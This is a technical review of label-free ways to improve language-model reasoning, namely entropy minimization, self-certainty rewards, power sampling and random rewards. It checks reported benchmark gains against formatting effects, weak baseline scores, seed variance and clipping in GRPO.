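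The model never sees the correct answers, so it can't memorize them, but this training can make it settle on one answer to each test question. The result is therefore good evidence that certainty training can adapt a model to a known batch of questions, as Tent did with images, and weaker evidence that the model would do better on new ones. This is a legitimate use of the method for someone with a fixed set of unlabelled questions, but the score isn't comparable with one from a model that has never seen the questions.

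Gao and colleagues trained the same instruct model on one question that was not in the tests, and its performance hardly changed. Practice on the test questions may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but they also used different training objectives and benchmarks, so we can't tell how much from this comparison.

### From mathematics to code

Zhao and colleagues made the closest comparison between an intrinsic and a verifiable reward. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. One version of the training, Intuitor, rewarded self-certainty, and the other rewarded correct answers. For the smaller models, both versions used identical settings. They tested the models on separate mathematics problems and on code, although the training included no code. In one of the coding tests, CRUXEval-O, the model must predict the output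 of a short Python function for a given input.

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no training | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | correct answers | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
| | self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | no training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| | correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| | self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
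| Qwen2.5-7B | no training | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| | correct answers | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| | self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | no training | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| | correct answers | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| | self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

In mathematics, rewarding correct answers worked better than rewarding self-certainty for the two smaller models, while self-certainty did as well or slightly better for the two larger ones. Most of the differences are small. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap on MATH500 is 12 problems out of 500. Zhao and colleagues more than closed this gap by having Intuitor sample 14 responses per problem instead of seven, which raised its score from 61.2 to 64.4.

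The untrained scores don't increase steadily with model size. Qwen2.5-7B starts below Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and both coding tests, so something other than ability must be lowering some of these base models' scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B's 71-point gain on GSM8K is an extreme case. Before training, the model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and training with either reward was enough to stop this.

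Intuitor's gains in mathematics came early. After ten updates, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1 on GSM8K and 61.8 on MATH500, slightly higher than at the end of training. When rewarded for correct answers instead, the model scored 75.8 and 59.6 after ten updates but later surpassed the Intuitor-trained version. The best one-shot results also came after about ten updates, although the one-shot method differs from Intuitor in its loss and amount of data.

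The gains in coding came later than those in mathematics, with accuracy on LiveCodeBench still rising after accuracy on MATH500 had levelled off. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on self-certainty raised the LiveCodeBench score from 9.3 to 15.3, a relative gain of 65 per cent, while training on correct answers slightly lowered it. This is the main evidence for Zhao and colleagues' claim that Intuitor generalizes better to code.

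But this result depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β. With β at 0.0001 or zero, the model scored lower than it had before training. The paper also gives two values of β for the main experiment, 0.005 in the text and 0.0005 in the appendix. It varies β only for Intuitor, so GRPO with correct answers might also have done better on code at another value.

The result for CRUXEval-O is more robust. Intuitor scored between 36.4 and 41.6 at all four values of β, above the 34.1 that GRPO scored when trained with correct answers.

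Intuitor's advantage on LiveCodeBench also disappeared in the larger models, where the two rewards were within one point of each other, but it kept an advantage of about four points on CRUXEval-O. With OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family, both rewards raised LiveCodeBench from 2.3 to 2.8 and lowered CRUXEval-O by about two points. Intuitor also raised the newer Qwen3-14B's MATH500 score from 79.4 to 83.4 but left its LiveCodeBench score almost unchanged.

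Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, with self-certainty as the reward and somewhat different settings. The model scored 15.3 on LiveCodeBench and 41.1 on CRUXEval-O, almost exactly what it scored after training on mathematics, so any gains probably did not come from new knowledge of programming. They may have come from a change in how the model approaches problems. Models trained with Intuitor often explained their reasoning in ordinary language before writing code, while models trained on correct answers usually wrote the code immediately.

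### Labels behind the label-free results

Labels influenced several of these results, although no certainty objective uses them. Gao and colleagues used labels to choose their training question. Someone without labels might instead look for a question on which the model's answers vary, but the answers can also vary when all of them are wrong.

They also compared learning rates and sampling temperatures on the same four mathematics benchmarks used for their main results, and they recommend the learning rate that did best there. Such tuning tends to produce settings that suit those particular tests, and a user with no labelled problems couldn't repeat it for a new subject.

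Agarwal and colleagues used their labelled validation set to decide when to stop training with RLOO and GRPO as well as EM-RL, so the comparison between the reinforcement-learning methods is fair in this respect. Choosing one of 100 possible stopping points conveys less than 7 bits of information, so the model can't have learned the answers to thousands of problems from the validation set. But the choice of stopping point still matters if accuracy falls when training continues too long.

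### Peak scores and random seeds

Gao and colleagues repeated their experiments with 16 random seeds, which determine the chance elements of a training run, such as which tokens the model samples. The average mathematics score differed by up to a factor of two between runs with otherwise identical settings. The scores in their table of starting models, including the one-shot result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, are peak scores.

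Higher training temperatures gave better average results, but the researchers favoured a temperature of 0.5 for the final results because it produced more variation and so a better chance of an exceptional run. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 runs will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The published score therefore shows what the method can reach, and a typical run would probably score lower.

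If the best run's average of 56.0 on the four mathematics tests was twice the worst run's, the worst run would have scored about 28, below the untrained model's 31.3. Selecting the best run also requires labels, because the entropy loss doesn't show which run is most accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the instability and call for work to reduce it.

Agarwal and colleagues report one score per method, with no range across seeds. Their much lower learning rate may well have made their runs vary less, but the table doesn't include the repeated runs needed to check this. The standard errors calculated above account only for the choice of test problems, and variation between training runs would add to them.

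The size of the gain also depends on how the model generates its test responses. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, both before and after training, so Intuitor's gains can't come merely from less random sampling. Gao and colleagues averaged over sampled responses, so part of their gain could come from that alone.

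## Can the same gains be had by changing only how tokens are chosen?

A sampling rule can also make a model's most probable tokens more likely, most simply by lowering the temperature. On MATH500, this alone raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by almost 20 percentage points, which is much of the gain reported for entropy training. Other rules adjust the logits at each step, or favour responses with a high overall probability.

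### Minimizing entropy during decoding

EM-INF, the decoding method of Agarwal and colleagues, adjusts the logits at each position before the software draws a token. It treats the logits as free parameters and takes 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent on the loss

L = max(H, δ)

where H is the entropy of the distribution that the logits produce. The floor, δ, worked best between 0.1 and 0.5 nats. Once the entropy falls below δ, the loss is constant and the logits stop moving. The software then samples a token, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

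Without the entropy floor, enough steps would turn EM-INF into greedy decoding. Even with the floor, EM-INF can be close to greedy decoding, because the most probable token has a probability of at least e^(−H), where H is the entropy in nats. This lower bound is about 0.61 when the entropy is 0.5 nats and about 0.90 when it is 0.1 nats.

EM-INF adjusts about 150,000 logits rather than the model's 7 billion parameters, so it adds little computation. Self-consistency, which samples several responses and takes the most common answer, takes more computation. On AMC, EM-INF performed as well as self-consistency with four responses while using a third of the computation. Combining the two methods helped less as the number of responses grew, because EM-INF makes the responses more alike.

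Agarwal and colleagues compared EM-INF with adaptive temperature, which also lowers entropy position by position. If the entropy at a position exceeds δ, the method searches for the highest temperature that cuts it to a set fraction of its original value without going below δ. The best settings used fractions between 0.4 and 0.6. If the entropy is below δ, the method leaves the distribution alone.

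### Can EM-INF reorder the tokens?

Adaptive temperature divides every logit by the same number, so it can't change the ranking of tokens. EM-INF can change the ranking, at least in principle. A gradient descent step of size η on the entropy H adds ηpᵢ(log pᵢ + H) to the logit of token i. The change is negative for tokens with probability below e^(−H), and most negative at a probability of e^(−H−1). Below that point it shrinks towards zero, so a moderately unlikely token's logit can fall more than a very unlikely one's.

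For example, the distribution (0.7, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.91 nats, and entropy minimization lowers the logit most for a token with a probability of about 0.15. A gradient step of size 1 changes the four logits by +0.390, −0.147, −0.139 and −0.104. The second token starts out three times as likely as the fourth, and the step reduces this ratio to 2.87, whereas halving the temperature would increase it to 9. Neither method can change which token is most probable.

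Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reordering helps EM-INF on difficult coding problems, where the model is often uncertain. But their proof that reordering can happen allows steps of any size. With plain gradient descent, a step can swap two tokens only if η exceeds e^(H+2), which is at least 7.4 and increases with the model's uncertainty. A series of smaller steps can't swap them either, because each step preserves the order. In the example, swapping the second and fourth tokens takes a step of about 25, which would also give the first token almost all the probability. Reordering may therefore have little effect on what the model writes. Comparing small and large steps would help settle the question.

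### How large are the gains?

Agarwal and colleagues tested the decoding methods on three instruct models. The mathematics scores below are averages over the five tests used in their training experiments. The physics test has 372 undergraduate problems on semiconductors. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Model | Temperature 0.1 | Greedy | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
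| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Physics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 18.6 | 18.8 | 23.7 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.4 | 23.7 | 25.8 | 26.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 20.4 |

The mathematics gains come from a small number of problems. EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score by 1.5 points, almost entirely through four more correct answers on AMC and two more on AIME. Adaptive temperature raised it by 2.8 points, over two-thirds of which came from eight more correct answers on AMC. Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of test problems alone.

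The physics results are more consistent. Across the three models, the baseline got 221 of 1,116 answers right, EM-INF got 262 and adaptive temperature got 258. These totals still come from one run per method, and all three models answered the same 372 problems.

Greedy decoding solved only 218. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lower entropy produces the gain, because greedy decoding has no randomness and so should get the full benefit. Adaptive temperature doesn't change how tokens are ranked, so any real advantage it has over greedy decoding must come from the randomness it keeps.

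For Llama, changing the decoding worked better than entropy training. The model averaged 23.1 on mathematics with adaptive temperature, compared with 19.9 to 20.5 across the three versions of entropy training that Agarwal and colleagues tried.

The best-known result for EM-INF comes from SciCode. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 4.6 per cent on the main problems with ordinary or greedy decoding, 7.6 with adaptive temperature and 10.7 with EM-INF. These scores correspond to three, five and seven of the 65 main problems. Even if EM-INF solved the baseline's three problems and four others, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight.

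SciCode also divides its main problems into 288 smaller ones. The same model solved 83 of these with adaptive temperature and 78 with EM-INF. The 7-billion-parameter model solved one main problem with EM-INF and two with greedy decoding. These results don't support a general advantage for EM-INF over adaptive temperature.

In May 2025, Agarwal and colleagues reported that EM-INF enabled the 32-billion-parameter model to match or exceed GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models that have since been superseded, on SciCode. With EM-INF, the model solved seven of the main problems, compared with six for GPT-4o, three for Claude 3 Opus and five for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight. On the smaller problems, GPT-4o scored much higher, with 35.4 per cent against 27.1 for the model with EM-INF.

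### Does entropy training store a low temperature in the weights?

Gao and colleagues varied the sampling temperature in models trained with one-shot entropy minimization. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests fell steadily as the temperature rose, and greedy decoding worked best. Models trained by reinforcement learning with correct answers often improved at higher temperatures. Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves some previously unlikely tokens to the middle of the ranking, where they are more likely to be sampled at a higher temperature, but they did not test this explanation directly.

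Entropy training may simply multiply all the logits by a constant, as lowering the temperature does. Raising the sampling temperature would then undo the training, which fits the trained model's fall in accuracy at higher temperatures. But untrained models can also do worse at higher temperatures, so the fall is weak evidence for this explanation.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) found that low-temperature sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 49.6 to 69.0 per cent without further training. This 19.4-point gain is about three-quarters of the 25.8 points that the same model gained from one-shot entropy minimization. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different starting scores and the entropy-trained model's result is a peak score.

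Intuitor's gains under greedy decoding also show that training does more than rescale the logits, since multiplying the logits by a positive constant would leave greedy decoding unchanged. But Intuitor rewards self-certainty, so its results might not carry over to an entropy loss.

Gao and colleagues provide evidence that entropy training does more than apply a fixed sampling temperature. They pooled the logits from 20 responses by each model and found that their skewness, or lopsidedness, was much higher after training. A fixed temperature multiplies every logit by the same positive number, which doesn't change skewness. The training could still resemble a temperature that varies from one position to the next, and some of the increase could arise because the models wrote different responses. A direct test would compare the trained and untrained models' greedy answers to the same problems.

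### Sharpening whole responses

Karan and Du sharpen the distribution over whole responses, whereas low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Their target is the power distribution, which gives each response y a probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is its probability under the base model. When α is above 1, this shifts probability from less likely responses to more likely ones. Low-temperature sampling at temperature 1/α raises each token's probability to the same power, but it gives a different distribution over responses because it normalizes at every token.

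The earlier example shows why. Token A begins two responses with a probability of 0.3 each, and token B begins one with a probability of 0.4. With α = 4, the two methods weight the first token as follows:

| First token | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 | 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 |
| B | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 |
| Chance of choosing B | 16 per cent | 61 per cent |

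Low-temperature sampling favours A because A is the more likely first token. The power distribution favours B because B begins the most probable complete response. The power distribution's weight for A is 0.125 times the low-temperature weight. This factor, 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴, is the penalty for the uncertainty that follows A. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) cites a general result by Ji and colleagues that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are those of low-temperature sampling multiplied by a factor for the quality of the possible continuations. The difference between the two decoding methods is similar to that between EM-FT, which sharpens each token choice on its own, and EM-RL-sequence.

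Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require adding up p(y)^α over every possible response, which is infeasible. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. The procedure builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The base model adds a block, sampling at a temperature of 1/α.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
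3. The software keeps the new version with probability min(1, r). Here r is the ratio of the new version's p^α to the old version's, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each one.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, the procedure moves to the next block.

With enough rewrites, the samples would follow the power distribution. Ten rewrites only approximate it, but accuracy stopped improving at about that number. The sampler itself uses no labels. Karan and Du chose α = 4 because it performed best, although MATH500 accuracy changed little above α = 2.

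The paper compares the method with GRPO, which learns from correct answers to the MATH training problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming exercises. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
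| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87 per cent of GRPO's gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Low temperature alone achieved 67 and 54 per cent respectively, so most of the improvement did not require power sampling. The two Qwen models have identical starting scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which is odd for different models and may be a copying error.

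Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval for all three models. The largest margin, 59.8 points for Phi, is weak evidence for power sampling because GRPO training had made that model worse at coding.

The improvement requires extra computation for every question. For a response of T tokens, the procedure generates about NT²/(4B) tokens in total, with N attempted rewrites per block and B tokens per block. For the average MATH500 response of 679 tokens, that is 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and the multiple increases with length. Karan and Du estimate that one pass over a set of questions takes about as much inference as one epoch of GRPO with eight responses per question, but a model has to be trained only once.

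### Faster versions and an independent test

Several papers in 2026 proposed ways to speed this up. One of them, *Power-SMC*, replaces the repeated rewriting with a batch of partial responses that the model extends in parallel. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the Metropolis–Hastings version and matched or exceeded its accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

Other methods use entropy to decide where to apply computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* skips blocks where the model is confident and rewrites mainly at uncertain positions. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, also starts its rewrites where entropy is high, because those positions are more likely to be important decisions. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) explores more continuations where entropy is high, the reverse of what EM-INF does there.

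Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, add a measure of how late in the network's layers the model becomes certain of each token. They report that this raises Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 70.6 with power sampling to 72.8. But their scores for ordinary sampling, low temperature, power sampling and GRPO match Karan and Du's to the last digit on every test and model the papers share. New experiments are unlikely to match so exactly, yet Meng and colleagues describe the GRPO models as newly trained. Their table therefore can't independently confirm the earlier results.

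Zhang, Lu and colleagues independently tested power sampling in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They used two Qwen3 base models and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same α and number of rewrites as Karan and Du, and compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, starting from the same models. The scores below are for MATH500.

| Model | Temperature 0.6 | Greedy | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
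|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

Power sampling improved every model, but by only 18 to 27 per cent as much as reinforcement learning did. This share is smaller than in Karan and Du's experiments partly because the baseline used a temperature of 0.6, which already provides some of the sharpening that their ordinary samples lacked. But the baseline can't explain the whole difference, because even with a low-temperature baseline, power sampling would account for 61 to 70 per cent of GRPO's advantage in Karan and Du's Qwen experiments. The reinforcement learning also differed. It doubled the average length of Qwen3-4B's responses on AIME, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500, whereas Karan and Du's GRPO lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH500 only from 600 tokens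 to 671.

The two studies also disagree about diversity. Karan and Du found that power sampling had a higher pass@k than the base model on MATH500 until the two converged at large k. Zhang and colleagues found that, with eight samples per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once using power sampling, compared with 408 using ordinary sampling. Only two problems were solved only with power sampling, so most of its gain came from solving the same problems more reliably.

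On the harder AIME problems, power sampling did not consistently beat even greedy decoding. With Qwen3-4B, power sampling scored 9.6 per cent on the 2024 exam and 13.8 per cent on the 2025 exam, while greedy decoding scored 16.7 and 13.3 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the model scored about 23 per cent on both exams. With Qwen3-8B, power sampling scored below greedy decoding on both exams.

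Power sampling also increased the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Sampling that favours probable continuations can favour repetition over new reasoning of the same length, as can a reward based on average certainty.

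## Do the gains reflect better reasoning, or formatting, weak baselines and familiar test questions?

Mathematics tests for language models usually require the final answer in a set form, such as inside the LaTeX command \boxed{}, so that software can find it. A response that reaches the right number but leaves out the box may be marked wrong. A model can therefore score higher by learning to format correct answers that it was already reaching. Its score could also rise without better reasoning if an unsuitable prompt made the score before training too low, or if its pretraining data included the test questions.

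### Right answers in the wrong format

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH500 by correctness and format as the model trained on its own certainty.

| Training steps | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong, correct format | Wrong, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
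| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

(The paper gives 235 right answers at step 40, but this seems to be the number of wrong answers. The two totals are apparently swapped, since the separate counts add up to 261 right and 235 wrong. The decline from step 0 is therefore 30 answers, not 56. Each row also falls four or five short of 500.)

By step 20, the model would gain 28 problems (5.6 percentage points) under a scorer that requires the correct format, but lose two under one that accepts any format. The early gain in this run therefore comes entirely from formatting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better formatting to shorter responses, which more often reach a final answer before the length limit.

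Training also put more wrong answers into the correct format. By step 20 the model was giving more correctly formatted answers, but the share of them that were right had fallen from 61 per cent at the start to 59 per cent.

The same effect could explain much of Intuitor's gain on MATH500. Zhao and colleagues trained the same base model on the same 7,500 problems with similar settings, and its score rose by 6.8 points, or 34 problems. Zhang and colleagues counted 31 right answers in the wrong format from the untrained model. The two groups may have used different prompts and scoring software, so the comparison is rough.

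Formatting may also help explain why certainty rewards do nearly as well as rewards for correct answers early in training. A response earns no reward for correctness if the software can't find its answer, so rewarding correct answers also teaches the format.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the formatting explanation by training models with a reward for correct formatting alone. On the 2024 AIME, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 0.110 to 0.156, while RENT raised it to 0.270. Formatting would account for a little under a third of RENT's gain. The remaining difference is only about three and a half problems out of 30, but RENT also beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and test. Chance is unlikely to explain that result, even allowing for the models and questions that the combinations share.

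A format reward stops providing a training signal once every response in a group has the correct format, while RENT continues to make the model more certain. Comparing the two therefore shows that RENT does something besides fix the format. But the model may only be learning to settle on one answer to each question, especially since most of the training used the test questions themselves.

Before training, five of the six models scored below 0.25 on GPQA, the expected accuracy from guessing among four options. One model might score that low by chance, but five doing so suggests that many responses contained no answer that the software could read. These models can improve to 0.25 by giving readable answers, without knowing any more science.

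### Starting scores that were too low

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared the reported scores before training with scores for the same models in Qwen's official releases and in standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were substantially too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly evaluated untrained model.

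The remedies they list require no training. These include using the recommended sampling temperature, allowing equally long responses, extracting answers more reliably and putting a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). The examples show a base model what form its answer should take.

*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarizes the objections to each of seven papers, including those on RENT, Intuitor and the methods of Agarwal and colleagues. Three of the seven used the model's own confidence as a reward. The seven do not include the paper on one-shot entropy minimization.

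The objection to RENT concerns its GSM8K result. The untrained model did not follow the answer format that the test required, and with the more common \boxed{} format it scored higher than the trained model. On this account, none of the GSM8K gain remains. The objection does not affect the AIME comparison, where the format-only control gives a separate estimate of the effect of formatting.

Chandak and colleagues object that Intuitor's trained models do not beat the base models' official few-shot scores. Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models without worked examples, so the two scores come from different conditions. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt that requires no training. A model that no longer needs examples in its prompt is still more convenient to use, but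 that is a smaller claim than improved reasoning.

According to the summary, Agarwal and colleagues' starting scores were low because they used a temperature of 0.1. This is unlikely to explain the low starting score on MATH500, because a low temperature greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score in Karan and Du's experiments. The prompt or the way answers were extracted is a more likely cause.

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of another of the seven papers, cites a starting score of 64.3 per cent for this model on MATH500, whereas the paper itself used 49.4. Two other groups measured 63.6 and 64.8. With 64.3 as the starting score, the reported gains change as follows.

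| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reported start | After training | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-FT | 43.8 | 67.2 | 23.4 | 2.9 |
| EM-RL-sequence | 43.8 | 67.2 | 23.4 | 2.9 |
| EM-RL-token | 43.8 | 70.8 | 27.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 43.8 | 71.8 | 28.0 | 7.5 |
| RLOO with correct answers | 43.8 | 73.0 | 29.2 | 8.7 |
| One-shot EM | 53.0 | 78.8 | 25.8 | 14.5 |

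The correction reduces the gains from labelled training about as much as those from entropy training. It leaves the differences between the trained models unchanged, so EM-RL-token is still 1.0 point behind GRPO and 2.2 behind RLOO. But their similar scores are less impressive if the methods are mostly correcting the same fault in the evaluation.

One-shot EM has the largest remaining gain. Its score of 78.8 is also well above the untrained model's 69.0 at a low temperature, so neither a better prompt nor less random sampling obviously explains the gain. But 78.8 is a peak score, and a typical run would probably score lower.

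Subtracting a better starting score from someone else's final score can also underestimate the effect of training, because a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score too. If it raised both scores equally, the original gain would stand. An equal rise is unlikely where training has already taught the model the required format, because a better prompt would then help the trained model less. Running the same evaluation on both models would show how much of the gain remains. Chandak and colleagues call for researchers to release their trained models and individual test responses, which would make such checks possible.

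Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using placeholder text from a typesetting package as the prompt improved the model's performance by 19.4 per cent without any training. The figure is probably in percentage points, as in the related experiments. The placeholder text did better than both Qwen's default prompt and the prompt from the standardized evaluation. It contains no mathematical advice, so the extra correct answers must come from abilities that the model already had.

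### Training to be less certain

In experiments on reinforcement learning with a single training question, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved greatly even when the only term left in the objective was a small bonus for high entropy, which trains the model to be less certain. If certainty training works because confident answers tend to be right, this bonus should have made the model worse.

Tianle Wang repeated the experiment with the original code, but removed the reward for correct answers, the KL penalty and weight decay, which normally keeps parameters small. The model sampled responses to one question at a temperature of 0.6, and each update raised the entropy of its next-token distributions. Its MATH500 score rose from 39.8 per cent to a peak of 63.8 per cent at step 60, which matched the original result.

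The gain doesn't depend on drawing more varied responses during the test. Wang first suspected the evaluation temperature, since many models do better at 0.6 than with the greedy decoding used in the test, but this model scored higher with greedy decoding at different stages of training.

The greedy result also rules out the simple explanation that training just flattens each distribution. One gradient step of size 1 towards higher entropy changes the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.44, 0.33, 0.23). Further small steps bring the probabilities closer together but never change their order. If the model had separate logits for every context, greedy decoding would therefore produce the same text as before training.

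A real model uses the same parameters in every context, so an update on one question can change which token is most likely in the answer to another. Such a change could make the model more likely to box its answer, finish within the length limit or choose a different style of solution. These effects need not be related to any change in the model's certainty.

Small EM-FT steps don't directly reorder the tokens either, so any improvement in its greedy answers must also come through the shared parameters.

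Entropy maximization can't keep working indefinitely, because it would end in a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which produces random tokens. The experiment shows that a limited amount can help, at least for a model with a low starting score. Baobao Algorithm Notes reports that the same model went from 36.0 to 73.6 after training on one question with a reward for correct answers. The final score is almost ten points above the entropy-maximization peak, so the correct answer seems to contribute something that the entropy bonus alone doesn't.

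### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. The random reward gives each response a 0 or a 1 by chance, and the incorrect reward favours wrong answers. The June 2025 version reports these gains on MATH500, in percentage points.

| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
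| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, one training question | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answer in \boxed{} | 13.8 |

Majority agreement is the reward in this table closest to a certainty reward, because it favours the answer the model already gives most often. It gained only 5.7 points more than the random reward, which produced almost four-fifths as large a gain without using any information about the model's preferred answer. The random reward also did better than the format reward, so formatting alone can't explain the result.

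These proportions depend on the starting score. Graphcore Research subtracts about 15 points from the gains in an earlier version of the paper, which leaves roughly 0 for the format reward, 5 for the random reward, 10 for rewarding incorrect answers and 15 for rewarding correct ones. This correction reduces the random reward's gain from about three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers to about a third. The estimate assumes a better evaluation would leave the trained models' scores unchanged, so the true proportion could lie between the two.

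The improvement is also specific to certain models. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 6.4 points when Shao and colleagues trained it with random rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an account by one of the paper's co-authors, offers a partial explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while working through a mathematics problem, although it can't run the code. Training with spurious rewards increased the share of responses that do this from about 65 per cent to over 90, and accuracy also rose. A model that can't reason well in code would not benefit from using it more often.

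### How can a random reward change anything?

A random reward does not, on average, favour any response over another. A single update may still change the model by chance, but the average update should be zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this fact to test four training algorithms on MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

As expected, two of the algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, improved performance only with correct rewards and left it flat with random ones. GRPO and its predecessor PPO changed performance considerably even with random rewards. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

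*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each token's probability can move while the algorithm reuses a batch of responses. The limit applies to the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the response. With a limit of 0.2, for example, the algorithm stops raising the token's probability once the ratio exceeds 1.2 and stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

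For a token that starts with a probability of 0.9, a ratio of 1.2 would require a probability of 1.08, which is impossible. The algorithm therefore never blocks an increase, but it does block further decreases below 0.72. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, and because the rule blocks only some of the downward pushes, the probability tends to rise. A token that starts at 0.01 can reach either limit, so it has no such protection. (If the algorithm makes only one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and the rule has no effect.)

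Oertell and colleagues found the same tendency without a language model, in a problem where a learner chose repeatedly between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

This drift resembles sharpening. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, confirm that clipping under spurious rewards lowers entropy and makes the model's outputs more deterministic. Training on random rewards may therefore be partly an indirect form of entropy minimization, in which case its success would not be evidence against entropy minimization. But they also conclude that minimizing entropy alone is not enough to improve performance. They add a model of how rewards can be misassigned to explain why spurious rewards produce gains even on uncontaminated tests.

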